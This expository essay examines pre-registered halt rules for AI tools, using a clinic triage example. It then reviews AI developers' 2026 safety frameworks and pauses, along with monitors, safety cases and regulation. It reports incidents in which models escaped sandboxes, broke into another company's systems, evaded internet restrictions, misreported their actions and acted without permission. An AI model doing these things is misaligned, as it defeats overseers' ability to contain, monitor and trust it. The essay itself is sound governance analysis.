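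One remedy is to publish the reasoning along with the limit. If the clinics can see that the 5% limit came from tolerating one injury a year, the developer can't raise it to 10% without claiming that two injuries are tolerable or that a miss is half as dangerous as first assumed. A milder first step, such as a return to restricted use, also helps. It is less humiliating than a shutdown, so the developer has less reason to set the limit for it too high to be reached.

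The second worry is that developers may tune their tools to a published test. This is a serious problem if they publish the test messages, but much less of one if they publish only the rule, because the developer wrote the rule and already knows it. So the developer can publish the limit, the definition of a miss and the method of choosing cases, while the medical director keeps the messages private. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends the same combination for tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour in AI models. Developers would register the kinds of harm, the sampling method and the decision criteria before deciding on deployment, and independent bodies would hold the test sets under controlled access.

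Publication can also make a bad rule harder to correct. Suppose the physicians learn that a miss is half as likely to injure someone as they had thought. The developer could then justify raising the limit from 5% to 10%, but doubling it would look suspicious to the public, so the developer may keep a rule it knows is wrong. It may also be reluctant to announce a mistake in the rule, such as counting the same patient twice.

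Dated amendments deal with most of this. The old version stays online next to the new one, with the reason for the change, and the new one applies only from the next test. Goldacre and colleagues disclosed their own change when they added two outcomes at the end of their study. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance, calls for evaluators to document and explain in the final report every departure from the plan. A developer could also apply a stricter limit at once but a looser one only after 30 days' notice and the clinics' agreement. The wait would delay some good corrections, but that rarely injures anyone as long as nurses can take over the work.

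Legal exposure is the hardest drawback to remove. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, and an injured patient's lawyer could cite a published limit that the developer had ignored. The developer's lawyers may therefore recommend wording such as "we aim to keep misses low", which is too vague to break or enforce.

Keeping the rule private doesn't fully solve this, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, and a secret limit that managers ignored may look worse than a public one. The developer can reduce the risk by promising only what it controls. For example, it can always keep a promise to turn the tool off on the day the count reaches 17 misses in 200, whereas a claim that the tool misses fewer than 5% of emergencies could turn out to be false even if nobody did anything wrong. The rule should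 also list its exceptions, such as the override for a faulty test, so that using one isn't a breach. Some risk remains, which is part of what makes the promise believable.

### Proving that the rule came first

When a developer publishes a rule together with the results, readers can't tell from this alone which came first. The developer can partly settle the question, without publishing the rule early, by getting an independent timestamp for a hash of the rule file. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file.

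1. The developer writes the rule in a file, with the limit, the cut-off and the number of cases.
2. Software converts the file to a standard layout, so that a stray space doesn't change the fingerprint.
3. A standard formula called SHA-256 turns the file into a hash of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different one.
4. The developer sends the hash to a timestamping service. The service adds the date and time and signs the whole with a secret key that only it holds. It never sees the rule.
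5. After the test, the developer publishes the file and the signed timestamp.
6. Anyone can now calculate the hash of the published file, compare it with the one in the timestamp, and check the service's signature.

If everything matches, the rule existed no later than the stamped time. To cheat, the developer would need a second rule with the same hash. Finding one for a rule it has already stamped would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Preparing two matching rules in advance would be easier but still take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly 3 followed by 38 zeros, which is far beyond any computer. The remaining weak point is the timestamping service, which could lie about the date, so the developer can also enter the hash in a public log that lets people add records but not quietly remove them.

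falsify, a free program for this purpose, comes with a small demonstration. A user registers a required accuracy of 0.85, and the test gives 0.934, which passes. The user then edits the file to require only 0.80. The program now reports tampering, although 0.934 satisfies either threshold, because the hash no longer matches.

This method leaves several ways to cheat. The first is to run the test on Monday, write a rule that suits the results on Tuesday, stamp it, and announce on Wednesday that the test has taken place. The timestamp is genuine, but it doesn't show when the test happened. The clinic has an unusually good defence against this, because it can test only on emergencies that patients report after the rule is stamped. If the developer stamps the rule on 1 March, nobody can have seen the results by then, because the patients hadn't written the messages yet.

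A developer can also stamp five rules, with limits from 3% to 15%, and later reveal whichever one the tool satisfied. falsify has an option to publish only the hash and the timestamps, which is useful for a rule that has to stay secret, but outsiders then can't tell whether the developer has one sealed rule or five. Publishing the full text at the start prevents this. (A developer who does seal a rule should add a long random number to the file. Otherwise a curious outsider who knows the rest of the text can calculate the hash for every plausible limit and see which one matches.)

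A timestamp also doesn't show that the reported result is true. The user of falsify types in the 0.934, and the program doesn't check it. *Safety cases we can check together* proposes that developers of large models run the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can provide evidence of which program it ran, and keep complete transcripts. They would also put a copy of the tested system in escrow and release it on a schedule fixed beforehand, so that people could later check that the company deployed the same system it tested. At the clinic, the medical director can get much the same assurance by running the test personally.

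And an early rule can still be a bad one. A developer could stamp a limit of 40% and keep to it faithfully.

Most developers don't need cryptography for the rule itself, because emailing it to 100 clinics leaves 100 dated copies that the developer can't alter. Hashes are more useful for the test messages, which have to stay secret. If the medical director timestamps a hash of the 50 messages and their labels before the test, the developer can't later drop or relabel a missed emergency unnoticed. The clinics can verify this without reading any patient's message if somebody they trust recalculates the hash.

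### What AI evaluators do at present

falsify works with an open format called PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest), which appeared in 2026. A PRML file contains the measure, the threshold, a hash of the test data and a few other details. The timestamps and log entries come from outside services, so a user doesn't have to trust PRML's author about the date.

Hardly anyone outside the project seems to have adopted the format. The author wrote all four versions of the software, in different programming languages, and they agree on every test case. *Independent cryptographic review of PRML*, the author's appeal for funding, concedes that this is still one person's work and asks for an outsider to try to break the programs. The author also used the format to register a public target of at least three outside contributors within 14 days. No one contributed, and the project published the failure.

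falsify's documentation includes a count meant to show why such a format is needed. Singapore runs a programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in which companies have specialist firms test their generative AI applications and then publish case studies. In only three of 29 case studies, according to the count, could a reader recover the rule that separated a good result from a bad one. PRML's author made this count and sells services based on the format through an Estonian company, so he is an interested party. He has published his classification of each document for others to dispute. The main result would survive several mistakes. If he had overlooked the rule in six more case studies, the total would still be nine of 29, or less than a third.

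The meaning of the count is less certain. According to the documentation, the programme asks companies in writing to publish their thresholds. In the slides for participants, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, IMDA (a Singapore government agency) and its partner AI Verify Foundation list "Interpretation/thresholds" among the expected outputs, but tell companies to make only "limited details (not actual test results)" public. A company could reasonably read this as permission to withhold its thresholds. AI Verify Foundation publishes the case study reports, but the test results stay with the company and its tester.

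So the count shows only that someone who reads these reports can usually learn how a company tested its product but not what result would have counted as a failure, which a clinic that wanted to buy the product would have to ask about. It doesn't show that 26 companies tested without a threshold, or that the other three chose theirs beforehand, since a report written after the test can include a threshold chosen at any time.

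The documentation also cites a reporting framework for AI evaluations, published in June 2026. Its preregistration field was empty for all 635 benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the form is new and the field may just not have been filled in yet.

Official guidance has begun to recommend making some decisions in advance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models with questions that software grades. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, one of its central recommendations is that evaluators first document what they are trying to measure and how they will use the results. It also recommends that they choose benchmarks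 that fit that purpose, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims beyond what they tested.

This is useful, but it doesn't require a halt rule. The message reader's developer could satisfy the recommendation by writing "we will measure missed emergencies and use the result to decide on release" without naming the miss rate that would prevent a release. In its comments on the draft, Princeton University noted that aircraft must meet specific reliability targets before they enter service, and suggested that similar thresholds should inform decisions about deploying AI.

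The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has built on NIST's draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells outside evaluators to specify what they are testing for before they develop or run a test. If they adjust the procedure, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, which is where a pass mark would belong.

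That record of changes matters because AI tests are so easy to repeat. A developer can try 15 prompts (the instructions given to a language model) in an afternoon and register the one that worked, which a drug company can't do with trials. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore offers a template in which researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether any early results shaped their hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts isn't misconduct, but readers should know about it. Researchers using the template must also decide in advance how to count refusals and garbled replies, which can matter as much as the unreadable photographs did in the IDx-DR trial.

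The message reader's developer could add both items to its public rule with almost no extra work. The developer would state how many versions it had already tried on other messages, and that a crash on an emergency message counts as a miss.

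## Halting and restarting: what AI developers have done

If the message reader misses 17 of 200 emergencies, the clinic turns it off that day. The clinic has to decide beforehand what turning it off covers, who will read the messages that night, who may order the halt and what would end it. Companies that build the largest AI models face the same choices, and in August 2026 OpenAI reached a point at which its published framework calls for a halt.

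### What stops, and on whose order

A developer can stop training, release or use. A halt on the message reader has to cover use, because the harm happens when a clinic relies on the tool. Stopping only new sales would leave 100 clinics running the faulty version, and stopping training would delay the repair.

Training and testing the most capable general models can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, the AI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI hadn't released the model responsible. A rule that only blocked releases could not have prevented the break-in.

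The clinic also needs a replacement for the tool. The clinic receives about 27 messages a day, so a nurse spending two minutes on each could read them all in just under an hour. But after two years of full use of the tool, the clinic may have assigned that time to other work. Switching the tool off for one planned day every few months would show whether the nurses can cope and whether the switch works.

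Different people should have the power to stop the tool and to restart it, because a mistaken restart can injure a patient, while a mistaken stop usually just takes some of the nurses' time. The clinic could let any nurse on duty switch the tool off for the night, but require both the medical director and somebody outside the clinic to sign before it is switched back on.

### A stricter test for restarting

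A restart should require new cases, as the specimen rule does, and a better result than would have been needed to avoid the halt.

Suppose the clinic halts the tool at 17 misses and restarts it as soon as it misses 16 or fewer in a new set of 200 emergencies. A tool that still misses 10% of emergencies passes that test 21% of the time. One that misses 8% fails about 43% of the time, so the clinic could halt and restart it for years while its miss rate stayed well over the 5% limit.

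Suppose half of all repairs cut the miss rate to 2% and the other half leave it at 10%. Nearly all the successful repairs pass the weak test, but so do 21% of the failed ones, so about one in six of the tools that return to use is still faulty. If the tool instead has to meet the specimen rule's standard for full use, at most eight misses in 311 emergencies, 83% of the successful repairs pass and almost none of the failed ones do. One clinic needs 19 months to collect that many emergencies, but 100 clinics would collect them in about six days, with the tool running in the background while nurses read every message.

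Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a comparable scheme for AI companies in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and tells the other developers, who pause similar work. The bar for resuming is higher than the bar for pausing, but Alaga and Schuett don't specify which safeguards would be enough for any particular capability.

A restart condition is harder to define for a general model than for the message reader. A repaired message reader misses fewer emergencies, so the clinic can use the number it misses to decide both when to stop it and when to restart it. A model that has learned to break into computers will usually keep that ability, so the decision to restart it has to depend on how well the safeguards work. If a company has set a threshold only for the ability, it has no standard for judging whether the safeguards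 are good enough.

### Promises to pause

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks and to define when a severe risk becomes intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, objected that the companies were choosing their own thresholds and judging whether their own models had crossed them, although the Seoul text called for "input from trusted actors".

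In 2025 Google reported that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and that a later version might reach the critical level within a few months. Google said it had sped up its work on safeguards. An early warning is good practice, and the clinic's rule has one at 11 misses. But Google alone decided where to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

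People in the field call promises of this form if-then commitments. If a model gains a certain ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it proceeds. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In an early edition, it found that every policy it covered set conditions for halting development and release if the safeguards were inadequate.

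Anthropic made the best-known promise of this type in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *Time* he was concerned that the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm if there were no fixed thresholds.

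Anthropic's argument has some force for companies racing to build similar models. It is much weaker for the message reader, because when that tool stops, the clinic's nurses take over rather than a more reckless competitor. Painter's objection applies even if Anthropic is right about the race, because a company can decide that it won't stop alone and still publish the point at which it thinks everyone should stop.

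The new policy relies on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic's plans include systematic "alignment assessments", which check whether its Claude models behave as intended, and a 90-day deadline for updating the public version of the principles it trains them on. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic meets that deadline, but missing it wouldn't trigger a halt.

### OpenAI's halt clause

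The first edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, barred further development of any model that still scored "critical", the level above "high", after the company had applied its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (second edition, 2025) has a halt clause for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a broad goal. The framework then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

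OpenAI's halt rule has a trigger, an action and a condition for restarting, but it is unclear whether "further development" means the model in question or every model at least as capable. The restart condition is also weak because, read literally, it only requires OpenAI to specify a standard, which the company could do quickly. Other parts of the framework go further by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is being developed, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

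Under the same framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders. These leaders run the company that built the model, unlike the medical director in the clinic's rule, who had no part in building the tool. OpenAI's preparedness team staffs the process. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that it remains.

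OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions make the exception narrower than Anthropic's, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met.

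Critics noticed gaps early in the second edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that edition, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) made a broader argument, stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

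### The July restart

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model got around its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Employees regained limited access some weeks later, under a new monitoring system. OpenAI had tested that system by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The monitors caught considerably more bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low in severity.

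A critic complained that OpenAI had made this decision without a published standard for restarting, and that the framework's exit condition was circular, since it defines Critical safeguards as whatever meets a Critical standard. The complaint seems right. The disclosure also shows the statistical problem with such a restart. The cases were old, so the developers could have built the monitors with them in mind. OpenAI said only "considerably more", without giving a miss rate, a number of cases, a limit or an interval. It did report seeing no serious circumvention since the model's return, which is useful evidence but came after the decision.

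A day later, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It had left these deployment safeguards off during that test to measure what the model could do, so the break-in doesn't prove that they had failed. It does show that a restart decision should state which activities it covers, since a company may be satisfied that one use of a model is safe while the danger is in another.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

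OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring the model for risky actions whenever it worked as an agent.

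OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described how the company was restarting this work. Right after the break-in, OpenAI had stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work separately. Some Astra training and tests met the new requirements and continued, but "a significant number of workloads" were still on hold. The company said it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

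The 18 August post also contains the clearest halt rule in OpenAI's announcements. If the monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. As under Rule B, the burden of proof is on those who want to continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The post doesn't explain what evidence would let a paused activity resume.

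On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Among other evidence, the model had broken out of a well-protected browser's sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release under the framework. It had restarted its largest training run four days earlier, on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold, and only a small group of testers would at first have access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

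### Did OpenAI follow its clause?

OpenAI had declared by 1 September at the latest that the clause's trigger had been reached, and there is a good case for dating this to 7 August. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy regulators, OpenAI explains that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. By that practice, being unable to rule out the Critical level was enough to meet the trigger.

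On a strict reading, OpenAI should then have halted all further development of Astra until it had specified a Critical standard, but work that met the new requirements continued. On a looser reading, those requirements were the Critical standard, so the clause allowed work to continue once OpenAI had specified them. OpenAI's announcements are closer to the looser reading. In them, OpenAI describes delays to "parts of" Astra's development and concludes that the safeguards are sufficient, but it doesn't mention the halt clause or identify any document as the Critical standard.

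Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. The framework's clause uses the word "halt", though "slow down" is a fair description of what the company did.

Outsiders can conclude only that OpenAI halted part of the work. They can't tell whether the clause allowed the rest to continue, because that depends on what OpenAI had specified and when, and the company didn't publish a standard that anyone could check. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but the promised update hadn't appeared by the time of the 18 August post. Still, the company announced its doubt within a day and delayed valuable work. The clause may have contributed to both decisions, though it was too vague to settle how much had to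 stop.

### Levels of ability instead of error rates

Most AI companies' rules are based on capability thresholds, unlike the clinic's rule. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but under the framework the final decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is understandable, since no single score shows whether a model can attack a power grid, but it gives a team that wants to continue plenty of room to argue for doing so.

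OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement leaves much room for interpretation. A model can reach it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI doesn't define a generation in numbers or say how many months count as "several". If it means six, the company would have made two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace before the rule applied. One critic has proposed replacing this with a measurable trigger that would require a halt once a model can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person two months. An independent body would do the measuring.

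Safeguards are easier to measure than abilities, and the Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to choose an "efficacy threshold" for each one. In the 1 September announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave neither the number of requests nor the threshold, so readers can't tell what figure would have stopped the release. The remaining 8.5% is equivalent to 17 misses in 200, which would shut down the message reader. If OpenAI had used 200 requests, the Wilson interval for that rate would run from 5.4% to 13.2%. Refusals are only the first of several layers of protection, so the figure doesn't show that Astra was unsafe to release.

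OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but the strength of the evidence from Astra's result depends on the number of tests. After 50 tests without an attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 7.1%, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.4%.

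### Halts by rule and halts after incidents

In September OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. The halt was broad, and the company later stressed the competitive disadvantage it had caused. But confidence is a poor restart condition, because nobody outside the company can observe it and pressure to resume can increase it.

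Days later, OpenAI cancelled the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI did so because the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said that the training pause didn't include this model and that the company hoped to train the same base model further. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business.

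Of the 2026 halts, this one is the most like an ordinary failed test, because OpenAI compared measured behaviour with a baseline. The published account doesn't show whether the company fixed that comparison beforehand. If it did, the comparison was a halt rule of the kind that compares each version with the last.

| What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | Published rule that covered it | What ended the halt |
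|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a model for long tasks (disclosed in July) | The model got around its sandbox | None cited | A replay of old cases with new monitors |
| Some training, for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in | None cited | Stronger security and monitoring |
| Astra work below the new security requirements (from 7 August) | Doubt about the Critical level | The halt clause, at least in part | Each type of work resumed when it met the requirements |
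| Training and testing of the most capable models (September) | An agent reached a public chatbot | None cited | Confidence in additional safeguards, by OpenAI's own condition |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Worse results for honesty and staying within its task | None cited | OpenAI cancelled the release |

Only the August halt of Astra work plausibly resulted from a preset rule. In the other cases, people learned something alarming and decided to stop. Such decisions can be quick and sensible, but they depend on who is in charge at the time. Three of the halts came only after a model had done something it shouldn't have.

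Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, the company said it made this decision independently of any safety incident. Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause, so the delay counts against the idea that developers stop only when a written promise forces them to. But because the delay was voluntary, it gives little assurance that the company would pause again.

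### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents should be required before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this ideal an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

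卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the proposed procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case, which covers how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
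4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
5. If a new problem undermines the safety case, such as a newly found security hole, all the affected runs pause.

OpenAI's guidelines are much closer to a working halt rule than the clause in the Preparedness Framework. The individual veto makes stopping easier than continuing, and the automatic pause works even when nobody is awake to trigger it. OpenAI also wants to publish its findings after serious incidents. But every reviewer with a veto works for the company, and the guidelines don't define how strong a safety case has to be. The dissenting report would help with the second problem if OpenAI published it. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it announced them.

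By November OpenAI was presenting its pauses as policy. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before internal use and again before public release. During research, models train without live internet access. OpenAI cites the training pause and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of how it paces its work. The reviews are useful because they fix when OpenAI has to decide, but the company wrote only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

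### What the law requires of published frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain significant changes to it, and the state can fine them up to a million dollars per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law sets the level of risk at which a company must stop.

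The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code define in advance which risks they will accept, and proceed with a model only if its risks meet those criteria. That amounts to a halt rule with a limit set by the company. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample framework based mainly on the code's safety chapter, with placeholders for developers to fill in.

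OpenAI's framework for California and the EU is the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework. Its top tier for cyberattacks has almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level. But under the Frontier Governance Framework, if a model's risk is unacceptable, OpenAI won't deploy it without further safeguards. Development may continue if the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires. To enforce that framework's halt clause, a regulator would therefore probably first have to show that the clause was part of OpenAI's legal commitments. A false public statement about how the company manages its risks might still break California's law.

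In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first would depend on whether people can still reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Such standards would address Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge, because a company that stops under a shared rule doesn't fall behind.

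People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards the thresholds by combining other tests with perplexity, which the company calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely continuations.

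Perplexity is a numerical measure, but it has serious faults as a trigger. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculated its published values on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.
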